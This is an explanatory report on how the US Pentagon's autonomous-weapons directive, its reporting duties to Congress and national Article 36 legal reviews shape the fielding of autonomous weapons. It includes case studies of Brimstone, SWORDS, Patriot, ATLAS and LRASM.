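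Other things changed around the same time. Horowitz notes that the war in Ukraine had shown the value of AI-enabled weapons when an enemy jams the radio links to remotely piloted ones. Demand for autonomy would therefore have grown even without changes to the directive, so a count of requests would be less useful than knowing what kinds of weapon the services had requested and when each became technically feasible.

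### Did the 2023 revision make approval easier?

Michael Klare and Paul Scharre both expected the directive's clearer procedure to help programmes get started. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, objected to the directive because she also thought it made autonomous weapons easier to develop. She told Breaking Defense that it was "not a policy of self-restraint".

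The best evidence that they were right is an official's remark in August 2023 that the review process had started. Nobody had triggered the full review by 2022, and the remark came within seven months of the revision. However, the war in Ukraine and better technology could also explain why the process started.

Horowitz, whose office wrote the revision, conceded in 2025 that it had not fully dispelled the myths about the directive and that they were still holding the Pentagon back. In June 2026 a Defense Department official repeated one of them, claiming that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The official may have been trying to reassure the public rather than instruct engineers. Still, if the department misdescribes the directive to the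 press more than three years after the revision, some programme offices probably misunderstand it too.

Developers of machine-learning systems regularly retrain them on new data, for instance when an enemy changes its equipment. Allen warned in his CSIS article that the review could become an insurmountable barrier if every round of retraining required a new review. He wanted the senior officials to approve the procedure for retraining and testing a weapon, and to specify in advance which new features would require another review. The revised directive's rule on modified weapons should exempt routine updates, but the Pentagon decides which changes are substantial enough for a new review, and no public case shows where it sets that threshold.

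Even if the revision worked well, it might not produce many approvals, because it also widened the exemptions and some weapons could now be deployed sooner without a review. The revision therefore seems likely to have made a review easier to begin and, for some weapons, easier to avoid. It is unknown whether it made approval easier to obtain, because nobody had completed a review under the old rules that could be compared with a new one.

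### What the Pentagon must now report to Congress

Congress has added three reporting duties through the National Defense Authorization Acts, the annual laws that set defence policy, and the Congressional Research Service lists all three. The duty to report on approvals is the most relevant here. DefenseScoop (2024) described it when the bill was still before Congress, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, has the text. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* details the newest duty, on waivers.

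| Fiscal year of the act | What the Pentagon must send to the defence committees | When |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 (section 251) | A description of any change to Directive 3000.09, with the reasons for it | Within 30 days of the change |
| 2025 (section 1066) | A report on lethal autonomous weapons, listing those that senior officials have approved, those with a waiver and those still under review, with the dates of approvals and waivers | Every year, from the end of 2025 to the end of 2029 |
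| 2026 (section 1061) | A notice of each waiver, with the reason for it, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration | Within 30 days of the waiver |

The 2026 act also adds legal reviews to the yearly report, which might let a committee see whether a weapon was waiting for the senior officials or for the lawyers.

The yearly reports could provide some of the information that Pentagon spokespeople will not. They should show whether the senior officials have approved anything and how often the Deputy Secretary has let a weapon skip the review. They could also give a rough idea of how long reviews take. If one report lists a weapon as under review at the end of December and the next gives an approval date in June, the review took at least five months.

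However, the reports don't have to show when everything else was ready, and they can't include weapons that nobody proposed. They also cover only lethal weapons, though the directive requires senior review for some others, such as autonomous weapons that use non-lethal force against people.

The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver. The act doesn't set a maximum length either, but a committee will learn from the waiver notices how long the Pentagon expects each waiver to last. It will also learn of each waiver within a month instead of waiting for the yearly report. The act requires the notices to be unclassified, with a classified annex if the Secretary of Defense considers one necessary. This makes the notices easier for a committee to publish but doesn't require publication.

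None of these documents appears to have become public. The first yearly report was due by 31 December 2025. When the Congressional Research Service updated its primer three months later, it described the reporting duty but cited no report or findings, even though its job is to inform Congress. It isn't publicly known whether the Pentagon delivered the report on time. The lack of known public waiver notices does not show that there have been no waivers.

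In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the directive's revision, which the White House had just ordered. Gallego (2026) asked, among other things, what safeguards protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about fielding autonomous systems. He had received no reply about a week later, according to NOTUS.

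The Senate's draft of the next defence act would go further by requiring the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. The draft's final passage was uncertain in July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

The White House's deadline for the new version of the directive fell in early September 2026. Under the 2024 act, the Pentagon must explain to the defence committees any changes to the directive, including changes to the senior review. The yearly reports must continue whatever the new version contains, because AGORA's text of the 2025 act also covers "any successor document". But the act only requires the Pentagon to list the approvals and waivers that exist. If the new version abolished the senior review or exempted most weapons from it, the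 lists could stay short while the number of autonomous weapons in use grew.

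## Do legal reviews of weapons reject or change them?

Legal reviewers often limit how armed forces may use a weapon, but the most detailed published surveys of their work name no weapon that reviewers rejected. One reason is that international law bans few weapons outright. Another is that reviewers can warn a weapon's sponsors early, and the sponsors can then withdraw it before reviewers reject it.

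These reviews also cover weapons that are exempt from the Pentagon's senior review.

### Who has to review weapons

The United States is not bound by Article 36 but has reviewed weapons since 1974, three years before the protocol existed. According to *New wars, new weapons?* (Daoust, Coupland and Ishoey, 2002), the Vietnam War had prompted the Pentagon to examine how well it was meeting its obligations under the law of war. Sweden also set up a review body in 1974, after criticising some of the weapons that the two sides used in Vietnam.

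According to Buchan, the United States denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Israel, which is also outside the protocol, takes a similar position. The Red Cross argues that a duty to review weapons also follows from the Geneva Conventions, because they require states to ensure respect for the laws of war. Buchan agrees only in part. He thinks the conventions oblige a state to check a weapon before its forces use it, while Article 36 also requires checks during research and development.

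A state with only the narrower duty could leave its one review until the weapon was finished, when a review is most likely to delay deployment. American practice goes beyond this minimum, since lawyers there can advise at many stages of a project.

By 2006 nine states had confirmed to the Red Cross that they had a review procedure. In *International Law and Weapons Review*, Jevglevskaja later counted at least 20, slightly more than the figure Buchan uses. Her evidence is stronger for Austria, Canada, New Zealand and Switzerland, whose reviewing authorities she interviewed, than for Russia, Italy and Finland, which she lists because they said at UN talks on autonomous weapons that they comply with Article 36. Two of the 20, the United States and Israel, are not parties to the protocol, which leaves 18 of the 174 parties she counted, or about one in ten.

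Other states may review weapons informally, as Daoust and colleagues point out, and some importers probably rely on the seller's review, although according to the Red Cross guide a buyer must do its own. Most countries have no known legal review that could delay a weapon. The list includes several of the largest arms producers, such as the United States, Russia and France, but not China. Jevglevskaja names China and Brazil as examples of states that have doubted the usefulness of these reviews for autonomous weapons.

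### How a review works

Someone first has to ask for a review, and project managers may not know that one is required. McClelland (2003), the British Army lawyer who reviewed its land equipment, writes in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36* that project managers changed posts every two or three years, so the lawyers had to keep telling new ones about the requirement. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes nine countries' procedures, based on their governments' answers to a questionnaire. In the Netherlands, the service that wants the weapon submits a request, while Swedish defence agencies must report every weapon project. The Pentagon's general policy doesn't specify who should ask for a review or when.

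McClelland divides a weapon's life into concept, assessment, demonstration, manufacture, service and disposal. He wants lawyers to give written advice at each point where managers decide whether to continue, because advice given at other times may not be considered properly. The first opinion can be provisional, and the lawyers can refine it as tests show what the weapon does.

Reviewers then collect evidence, usually starting with the manufacturer's technical data. Dutch reviewers never accept a manufacturer's assurance that its weapon is lawful, and they can ask for more tests. Reviewers in Belgium and Britain can also arrange their own tests.

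The clearest way a legal review can cause delay is by asking for missing evidence. Daoust and colleagues report that the United States can delay a purchase if the information about a weapon is inadequate. McClelland warns that a committee of senior people cannot meet often, so a request for further evidence may entail "a considerable delay". Norway's committee, for example, has to meet only twice a year, although it can meet more often. If it met only twice a year and asked for one more test, the project might wait six months for an answer even if the test took a week. A single reviewer is more flexible but can end up with a queue of weapons to review.

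Britain, the Netherlands and New Zealand can speed up a legal review in urgent cases. The Pentagon told SIPRI that it had no fast track for legal reviews, although it had one for buying weapons. None of these governments gave an average time for a review. Britain said only that a review could take as long as the weapon's development.

### The legal tests

American reviewers start with three questions, and most other reviewers ask something similar:

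- Does a treaty or customary rule specifically ban this kind of weapon, as with chemical weapons?
- Is the weapon of a kind that causes unnecessary suffering?
- Is it inherently indiscriminate, meaning that its users cannot aim it at military targets or confine its effects to them?

If the weapon passes, the reviewers look for legal restrictions on its use. They consider how forces would normally use it, not every possible misuse. A rifle is a lawful weapon even though a soldier could murder a prisoner with it.

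The second question requires the most judgement. The International Court of Justice defined unnecessary suffering as harm greater than that "unavoidable to achieve legitimate military objectives". In 1997 a Red Cross project tried to make the test more objective. One of its proposed criteria would have counted against a weapon if its design caused more than 25% of its victims to die in the field or more than 5% to die in hospital. According to McClelland, government experts objected at a 2001 meeting that the criteria left out military necessity. The objection is logically sound, because a reviewer cannot say whether suffering is unnecessary without knowing what the weapon achieves. But the objection also gives an armed force that badly wants a weapon a way to justify it.

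Most weapons pass these tests even when the reviewers are strict. The Pentagon told SIPRI that most weapons are lawful in some circumstances and unlawful in others, and that questions about targeting generally do not determine whether the weapon itself is lawful. Germany said that law alone settles only a small number of cases. In the rest, its reviewers supply criteria for a decision that also depends on politics, military need and money.

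Some countries ask their reviewers to look beyond existing law. Dutch reviews consider ethics, policy and possible bad publicity. Norway's can include ethical concerns and legal rules that are likely to bind the country soon. Buchan argues that Article 36 itself doesn't require reviewers to consider these factors, so a weapon that fails on these grounds has failed under national policy, not Article 36.

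### What reviewers are known to have done

The Netherlands provides the best evidence that reviews change how forces use weapons. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, Dutch reviewers have approved "very few" weapons or types of ammunition without conditions. These conditions bind all of the country's armed forces. Belgian reviewers used research on how non-lethal projectiles affect the body to suggest lawful ways of using them, including guidelines on safe distances.

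Neither account covers what the forces would have done without the lawyers. They might have kept the same distances anyway, or the manufacturer might have recommended them. The Dutch record is still hard to dismiss because it covers nearly every weapon the reviewers have seen. At least some of those conditions also presumably went beyond what the services would have chosen.

The Dutch account also helps explain why refusals are hard to find. When reviewers are likely to reject a weapon, they tell the service early so that it can withdraw its request or propose a different weapon. A project can therefore end without a formal rejection. The Netherlands has not published the number of withdrawn requests.

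In 2007 a Swedish official told a meeting in Geneva that his country's reviewers could ask the authorities to modify a weapon, consider alternatives or restrict its use, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 3rd meeting* (2009). He gave no example of a weapon that had changed. The United States can stop a purchase on legal grounds and remove weapons from its stocks, but Daoust and colleagues don't give an example of either.

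Such examples may also have become harder to find. The public could once get most of the Pentagon's review records on request, but by 2017 the Pentagon was telling SIPRI that the records were classified because they contained commercial and military secrets.

The consequences of a negative finding vary widely between countries. The Australian entry below comes from Daoust and colleagues and describes practice in 2002. The others come from Boulanin and Verbruggen.

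| Country | Who reviews | What a negative finding does |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | An independent body of legal, military, medical and technical experts | It is not legally binding, and the agency that wants the weapon can appeal to the government |
| Norway | A committee under the Chief of Defence | It is advice with "significant weight", which the chief or the minister can set aside |
| United Kingdom | Military lawyers from all three services, with a check by another lawyer | It goes to the Ministry of Defence as formal legal advice |
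| Australia | The Department of Defence | It is not legally binding, but would prevent the purchase |
| New Zealand | The Director of Defence Legal Services | It is binding, with no formal appeal |
| United States | Lawyers in the part of the Pentagon that is buying the weapon | The purchase cannot go ahead |

Sweden's reviewers, the most independent in the table, cannot block a weapon by themselves. The reviewers who can, those in New Zealand and the United States, work for the defence organisation that would use the weapon.

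### The blinding lasers of 1995

American anti-personnel lasers are the best-known case of a weapon that passed legal review and then met political opposition. By the usual account, US Army lawyers concluded in 1988 that using lasers against enemy soldiers would not violate the law of war, even though the lasers could blind them. Broadly, they reasoned that if a soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy dead, it is hard to call blinding him unnecessary suffering.

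In September 1995 Defense Secretary William Perry announced that the United States would not use lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The following month, states adopted a protocol banning such weapons. The protocol did not bind the United States until 2009, so for more than thirteen years only U.S. policy kept the country from using them. Daoust and colleagues include the protocol among the treaties that reviewers must now check.

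Officials gave up the lasers even though their lawyers considered them lawful, and a treaty later made that choice much harder to reverse. The treaty's ban is narrow and does not cover, for example, lasers that only dazzle people. In 2006, The Army Lawyer published an article whose title described lasers as lawful non-lethal weapons.

The result of a review could also have depended on when it took place and whether the reviewer considered likely changes in the law. Under Norway's current rules, a reviewer in the summer of 1995 would have had reason to warn that a ban was coming, but a Belgian reviewer would not, because Belgium's reviews do not anticipate changes in the law. The same difference could affect reviews of autonomous weapons, since states have been discussing a treaty on them. A reviewer who applies only existing law cannot reject a weapon on the grounds that a future treaty might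 ban it.

### What autonomy adds

With most weapons, reviewers can leave the choice of target to a commander. With an autonomous weapon, the software makes part of that choice, so reviewers have to assess in advance how well it can tell soldiers from civilians. That can depend heavily on its training data and on where forces use the weapon.

Suppose a drone encounters 1,000 civilian vehicles in tests and attacks none of them. If the tests were independent, reviewers could be about 95% confident that its error rate in those conditions was below 0.3%. But if all the tests took place in a desert in summer, reviewers would learn little about how the drone would perform in a snowy city with different vehicles.

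Buchan describes several further problems. Developers often cannot explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so a good test record might partly reflect luck. A weapon that keeps learning in service may start to behave in ways that nobody tested. Enemies can also deceive a weapon's software, for instance by altering a school bus so that it registers as a military vehicle. He thinks technical experts should have to satisfy the reviewers on these points. If they cannot, the reviewers may have to limit the weapon to defensive tasks or predictable settings, or require direct human control. If even those limits would not work, they should reject the weapon.

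This gives lawyers stronger grounds for rejecting an autonomous weapon than for rejecting most rifles or shells, but there is no publicly known case of lawyers rejecting an autonomous weapon.

Reviewers also have to decide which software needs a review. Article 36 covers "means" of warfare as well as weapons, and Buchan argues that this includes Israel's Lavender, which marks suspected militants as possible targets, even though people make the final decision. He notes that American reviews cover only weapons and weapon systems. In the United States, software that recommends targets could therefore fall outside both the senior review and the mandatory weapons review, unless officials treated it as part of a weapon.

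### When an update needs a new review

A weapon's software can change after lawyers have approved it. Buchan thinks that only a material change requires a new review, such as giving a program that defends a state's own networks the ability to attack an enemy's. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not require one. Australia's 2024 guide goes further by extending legal review across an autonomous weapon's whole life, including its time in service. The Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* sets out a similar model, in which lawyers inform the designers at the start, decide whether the weapon is lawful before forces use it, and then monitor it during the conflict.

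Retraining is harder to classify than either of Buchan's examples. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by two US Army lawyers, discusses a case from a 2025 symposium in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and an autonomous weapon stops recognising the tanks. Engineers may need to update the software within hours. If soldiers' modifications substantially change a weapon's intended use or expected effects, Army rules invalidate its legal opinion and require a central office to review the weapon again.

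The new software would have the same intended use, attacking tanks, but its effects might be different. For example, the update might raise the share of disguised tanks the weapon recognises from 40% to 85%, but also raise the share of tractors it mistakes for tanks from 1% to 6%. Most lawyers would probably want to see the error rate for tractors before approving the update. Nobody would know that rate without testing, so the Army might have to test the software just to find out whether it needed a legal review.

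The speed of a review matters much more here than for a new weapon. A two-week review can go almost unnoticed in a ten-year development programme. But if an update is ready in a day and the lawyers start only then, the review delays it by two weeks, and the enemy may have changed its disguise again by the time it is approved.

The two lawyers call the central office a "single point of failure" that cannot keep up with this kind of change. They propose letting field lawyers make a first assessment, letting regional commands review changes to a weapon that headquarters has already cleared, or creating a faster board for critical cases. They also want the Army to define more precisely when retraining counts as a substantial change. That definition might save the most time, because units could then send routine updates straight to the troops.

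Their warning should be taken seriously because they know the system and generally admire it. But they describe a risk without giving an example of an American update that was held up for a legal opinion. Faster review also has drawbacks. A lawyer in a combat unit is under more pressure to say yes, and Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers will always have the technical knowledge to judge AI-enabled weapons.

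### Do reviewers serve the people who want the weapon?

Most reviewers work for a defence ministry or an armed service, as do the people who request the weapons. Critics reasonably suspect that this makes refusals rare. Reviewers' careers may depend on superiors who want the weapon, and military lawyers can lose their posts, as several senior ones did in the US in 2025. The UK government (2016) presents its reviews as a way to assure commanders, politicians, the public and allies that British weapons are lawful, and a review that approves a weapon serves that purpose more easily than one that rejects it.

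Such assurances can be wrong. In a case highlighted by the campaign group Article 36, Nick Harvey, a British defence minister, told MPs that a review had found certain weapons permissible under the Geneva Conventions, when no review had taken place. Harvey apologised for what he called an error made in good faith and ordered a review. By then he had defended the weapons in Parliament, which made it awkward for his officials to find against them. The case shows that a minister's word is weak evidence that a review has happened, though one case doesn't show that Britain often skips them.

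Defenders of legal reviews can reply that the most useful legal work happens before the formal review. In the United States, developers may consult lawyers before anyone issues an opinion. A checklist from FMV, the Swedish defence procurement agency, bars engineers from designing weapons that violate international law and requires projects to notify the reviewers at an early stage. If this early work succeeds, reviewers will see few weapons they need to reject.

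The reply is partly persuasive, and the Dutch practice of warning services early supports it. It would be stronger if a government could name a design that changed after such advice. Ruling out plainly illegal weapons is also a modest achievement, because few engineers try to build them. A more revealing case would be a weapon of uncertain legality that a service badly wanted but abandoned or changed after legal advice.

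Reviewers can give early advice without being part of the military. Sweden's reviewers are independent, and the country requires its agencies to involve them early. In 2007 its government listed independence first among four criteria for a sound review system. The others were that reviewers should have the authority to carry out reviews, that the armed forces should routinely report planned weapons to them, and that the public should be able to see decisions and request reviews. Few of the published procedures come close to meeting all four.

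Independent reviewers would probably be more willing to reject a weapon, but they would still have to base a rejection on existing law. Article 36 reports that the Red Cross has argued that questions about the human role in the use of force cannot be left solely to national reviews. The Red Cross wants states to agree on limits to autonomy. Without such limits, two honest reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same autonomous weapon.

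## Have autonomous weapons been redesigned or restricted to meet the rules?

A few autonomous weapons have been redesigned or restricted, but more because of rules of engagement and commanders' worries than because of formal reviews. The clearest example is Brimstone, a British missile that gained laser guidance largely because the rules of engagement made it hard to use its original way of finding targets. American commanders also restricted the Patriot air defence system and an armed ground robot called SWORDS, mainly because they did not trust the machines to work properly. The US Army reworded its description of ATLAS, a targeting system for armoured vehicles, without any known change to the design. The dispute over the LRASM anti-ship missile is about which of the Pentagon's categories it belongs in.

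None of the published accounts discussed here attributes a change to a weapons legal review. The Pentagon's senior review cannot explain what happened to SWORDS or the Patriot, because it did not exist until 2012, or to Brimstone, because it has never applied to British weapons.

| Weapon | Limit | Who set it | What changed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brimstone | A person must watch each attack | Britain, through its rules of engagement | The missile gained a laser seeker and kept its radar mode | Under two years |
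| SWORDS | No mobile combat missions | Senior Army leaders | The robots stayed in fixed positions | Less than a year |
| Patriot | No launch without a second look | Commanders in the 2003 Iraq war | Crews put their launchers on standby | Days |
| ATLAS | A soldier must fire the gun | The Army | The wording of a notice, and later the name | About two weeks for the wording |
| LRASM | An operator must select the target | The Pentagon, through its definitions | Nothing known | Not applicable |

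### Brimstone

Britain designed Brimstone at the end of the Cold War to stop large numbers of Soviet tanks. Lake explains in *Brimstone proves a sure-fire success* that the missile's radar seeker could search for vehicles by itself, tell valid targets from invalid ones and confine its search to a chosen area. The crew could fire and fly away. The missile reached the Royal Air Force's Tornado jets in March 2005, by which time Britain was fighting insurgents in Iraq.

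The radar was poorly suited to that war. Defense Media Network's *Dual Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* points out that a school bus full of children has much the same radar signature as a pickup truck full of insurgents. It also reports that new rules of engagement required a person to watch each attack until impact, which made the self-guiding missile "unusable".

A trade article is weak evidence for a claim about rules that Britain keeps secret, but other evidence also supports it. FlightGlobal reported in June 2008 that Brimstone's radar seeker and fire-and-forget mode had been a challenge for military planners since the missile entered service. According to Lake, the air force made an urgent request in 2007 for an upgrade that would put a person in the loop and let the missile work under restrictive rules of engagement. In its data sheet *Brimstone* (2017), the manufacturer,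 MBDA, also advertises operator control as a way to meet such rules.

MBDA added a small laser seeker alongside the radar and revised the software. Someone points a laser at the target and the missile homes on the reflection, with or without help from the radar. The upgraded missiles entered service in 2008. The air force had large stocks of the original to convert, which presumably helped. By comparison, CSIS says the original missile arrived about four years late because of work on its guidance software and on the Tornado.

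The rules were probably not the only reason for the change. The head of the air force said in 2008 that the upgrade would make the missile more capable against the targets Britain was then facing. MBDA's *Brimstone datasheet* (2023) recommends laser-only guidance for stationary targets that show up poorly or not at all on radar, and many insurgent targets were of this kind. The air force might have wanted a laser eventually even if its rules had allowed radar-only attacks. But that doesn't explain why it specifically asked for a person in the loop.

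The claim that the rules made the original missile unusable in Afghanistan needs correcting. The Harriers Britain flew there could not yet carry Brimstone, and the Tornados that replaced them were not due until early 2009, when the upgraded missile was already in service. The problem must have arisen over Iraq, or while the air force was planning for Afghanistan.

The radar mode was eventually used in combat in Libya on 15 September 2011, when two Tornados fired 24 Brimstones at armoured vehicles near Sebha and radar guided each missile to a separate target. The British government's *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya* (2011) described this as the first use of the technique in action, after years of firing the missiles one at a time with laser guidance. Observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire, and the government thought the missiles had probably hit more.

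The air force had the radar mode for six and a half years before using it in combat. NATO had already located a large group of armoured vehicles near Sebha, a situation much closer to the one the mode was designed for than a street in Iraq. Britain's rules seem to have restricted the mode only where civilians and fighters were mixed together.

This also suggests that lawyers had not found the radar mode unlawful in itself. Britain joined Additional Protocol I in 1998, so it should have reviewed the missile before putting it into service in 2005 with radar as its only guidance. The government and its commanders restricted the mode later, when they decided how to fight a particular war. They could loosen the restriction without another redesign, and MBDA still offered the fire-and-forget mode in 2023.

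### SWORDS

Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of the SWORDS programme, told the Wired blog Danger Room that the armed robots were still in Iraq (*Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)*, 2008). He was denying part of a popular story, which is that the Army sent three of the robots to Iraq in 2007 and pulled them out when one swung its gun around unprompted. Defense One's *US Military Changing ‘Killing Machine’ Robo-tank Program After Controversy* (2019) later repeated a version of that story.

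SWORDS, a robot armed with a light machine gun, was not autonomous, because a soldier controlled it from a terminal. It is relevant here because it is often cited as an early case of the military becoming afraid to use armed robots.

The robots stayed out of combat. Senior Army leaders were uncomfortable sending them on combat missions for safety reasons, so soldiers kept them in fixed positions behind sandbags, Magnuson reported in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* from an interview with Robert Quinn, an executive at the manufacturer, Foster-Miller. Quinn asked why anyone would use a robot for that when they could "just put it on a tripod". An Army statement quoted in Shay's *Pandora's Box* (2010) confirms that the robots did surveillance and guard work and had not fired in combat.

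Fahey and Foster-Miller agree that the robot moved when it shouldn't have, but their accounts of the fault differ. Fahey told a conference that the turret had moved without a command and that "everybody lost confidence in it", although the gun never fired by itself. Foster-Miller told Danger Room that there had been three uncommanded movements, all before the robot passed a safety certification in 2006. One came from a loose wire and one from a broken solder joint, so the company duplicated the wiring and double-soldered the connections. In the third, testers left the robot on a 45-degree slope for two and a half hours until its motor overheated and shut down, and it slid backwards. The company was hoping for more orders, so it had good reason to present the faults as past.

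A spokesman also blamed limited funding for holding up 80 more robots that the Army had approved, according to *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (2007). The Army had planned to send 18 robots in the spring of 2005, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*, but it sent only three, which arrived in June 2007. The safety certification fell between those dates, but it isn't clear how much of the delay it caused.

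Most of the public argument about ethics and law came afterwards. Shay, an Army officer writing at the Naval War College, argued in 2010 that armed ground robots would make violations of the law of war more likely and undermine counterinsurgency. She thought the Army had been wise to stop the trial but left open whether it had done so because of technical problems or policy. Fahey was more direct, saying that the Army had developed SWORDS under an urgent request, without thorough engineering, and feared that one bad accident could keep armed robots out of service for ten or twenty years. Doubts about the gun's reliability would have been reason enough for commanders to keep it behind sandbags, without a legal opinion.

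Quinn's complaint about the tripod looks weaker now. *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian ground robot with a heavy machine gun defended an intersection for 45 days in the summer of 2025. Drones spotted Russian troops and passed their positions to the robot's remote operator. The robot was useful because it held a position that would otherwise have needed infantry. A similar job in Iraq might have justified SWORDS even under the Army's restrictions.

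### Patriot

The Patriot has two main modes for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

When the Army fielded the Patriot in January 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, explains why in *Patriot Wars*. The engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was designed for use at the edge of space, in a war where almost any risk was acceptable. The Patriot worked lower down, in crowded airspace where it was easier to mistake one object for another. Early studies, including Hawley's, suggested that the software could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations involving aircraft.

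For about seven years, the Army had an autonomous mode but instructed its crews to leave it off. The Army restricted it for engineering and psychological reasons, and Hawley does not mention a legal objection.

It ended with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which were too fast for people to handle step by step. Hawley says the Army left the war far too confident in automatic mode. He warned colleagues about this in 1992 and "got nowhere".

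In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and then a US Navy F/A-18. These were two of the system's eleven engagements against supposed ballistic missiles. Hawley called this 18% friendly-fire rate unacceptable in a report for the Army Research Laboratory.

After the first shootdown, commanders had units put their launchers on standby. The software stayed in automatic mode, but units could not fire a missile until someone returned a launcher to ready. This let people check each target a second time. The change took only days because it required no new equipment or software.

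The commanders had required a human decision before the weapon fired, but this did not prevent the second shootdown. Radio interference created a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, apparently meaning only to prepare them. He did not realise that he was giving an order to fire. The batteries under his command were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and destroyed the F/A-18.

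The National Interest's *Fact*, a secondhand account, reports that commanders then barred crews from using fully automatic mode. In 2004 the general in charge of air defence artillery requested a review of how crews worked with the system. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that he was worried about their "unwarranted trust in automation". In Hawley's view, the Army had failed to prepare its crews to supervise an automated weapon, which is a different job from operating one by hand. Hawley is not neutral, because his account supports his own earlier warning, but it is detailed and criticises his own employer.

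Commanders imposed these restrictions without an outside rule, after accidents that killed allied and American aircrew. The Pentagon's later directive would have changed little, because it exempts this kind of supervised defence from the senior review.

### ATLAS

In February 2019 the news site Quartz found an Army notice seeking ideas from companies and academics for ATLAS, the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System. According to the notice, the system would let armoured vehicles "acquire, identify, and engage targets" at least three times faster than crews could by hand. Quartz called the vehicles "AI-powered killing machines" in its headline. The notice took the Pentagon's central AI office by surprise, according to Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019).

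The Army soon added a paragraph to the notice. Quartz's *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank?* quotes the addition in full. In the addition, the Army stated that all autonomous functions in weapons remained subject to Directive 3000.09, that the Pentagon's policy had not changed, and that officials would check every use of AI in the project against legal and ethical standards. An Army official told Defense One that the Defense Secretary's office had "suggested" the changes. The Army also drafted new talking points.

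The Army's ATLAS gun was semi-autonomous and already required a soldier to fire it, but the Army had described it in language that suggested an autonomous weapon. Breaking Defense's *ATLAS* (2019) reports that within a week of the first Quartz story, the project's engineers explained that the gun could not fire unless a soldier pressed a palm switch. They are unlikely to have redesigned the firing mechanism in that time.

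The name changed too. By October 2020 the second "A" in ATLAS stood for "Aided", as in Thompson's (2020) Army video, *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)*. The Army may have been returning to its usual wording rather than responding to the bad press. One of the engineers had told Breaking Defense that the Army had long preferred "assisted" to "automated" target recognition, because "automated" played down the human role.

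Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and critic of autonomous weapons, thought the label mattered less than how easily the Army could remove the need for human approval. He called ATLAS "lethal autonomy in all but name" and worried that soldiers under pressure would approve whatever the system proposed. Michael Horowitz, then an academic, told Defense One that the new wording sounded like a good step, but he wanted any revision to make clear how autonomous the system was and how much control people would have over its use of force.

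The rewording does not seem to have made Bruce Jette, the Army's acquisition chief, more cautious. In mid-2019 he ordered work on what he called a "fully autonomous turret" using the ATLAS technology. Breaking Defense's *Army To Test ATLAS Robotic Gun* (2019) reports that ATLAS would have no physical connection to the trigger, but that Jette was interested in looser control later, such as a person approving five targets and the gun then shooting those five by itself. That could still count as semi-autonomous under the directive, because the person would have approved each target. A few months later, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019), Jette described a system that could pick targets and fire without human involvement, with an interface added afterwards for any "safety concerns".

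The prototype the Army showed reporters in October 2020 was more modest. C4ISRNET's *How the Army plans to revolutionize tanks with artificial intelligence* (2020) describes a rotating infrared sensor that scanned the area and software that put pictures of possible threats on a touchscreen. When a soldier touched one, the gun swung towards it and the system recommended ammunition. The soldier could then fire, change the settings or break off. In later tests on the Abrams tank, commanders still chose the targets and the ammunition, according to The War Zone's *M1 Abrams Tank Tested With Artificial Intelligence Targeting System*.

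The directive, the engineers' own views or the difficulty of the technology may have held back Jette's more ambitious version between 2019 and 2020, but the published accounts don't show which. The documented effect of the public pressure was a paragraph promising to follow a policy that already applied.

### LRASM

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) can fly around defences and use its own sensors to find an enemy ship, even if it loses contact with the aircraft that launched it. The Pentagon treats it as semi-autonomous because an operator selects the target before launch. Critics, including the physicist Mark Gubrud, argue that the missile itself selects a target when it determines which of several ships matches its instructions.

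The disagreement is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose an operator picks out a destroyer and launches a missile that takes half an hour to arrive. At 30 knots, the destroyer could by then be up to 15 nautical miles from where the operator saw it, in any direction. The missile may have to search an area of about 700 square nautical miles, which could contain merchant ships and other warships. Its software must then identify the destroyer among them.

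Supporters of the Pentagon's label would say that the missile only finds what a person has already chosen, and that hitting the wrong ship would be an error rather than the missile selecting its own target. Their argument is reasonable if the operator has identified one ship or one group of ships. It is much less convincing if the instruction is to attack any destroyer of a certain class, because the operator may not know which ships are there.

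The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* covers guided munitions "capable of automated target selection" but lists them under autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons together, so its wording doesn't settle which category a given missile belongs to. Because the category depends on the operator's role, the same missile could be semi-autonomous on one mission and autonomous on another, and outsiders cannot check how the Navy and Air Force plan to use it.

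The Pentagon does not appear to have classified LRASM as autonomous and then relabelled it. But the classification mattered, because if the Pentagon had classified the missile as autonomous, it would have needed the senior review or a waiver. LRASM entered service on B-1 bombers in December 2018, when, by the Pentagon's account, no weapon had yet had to undergo that review.

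## What else slows the fielding of military autonomy?

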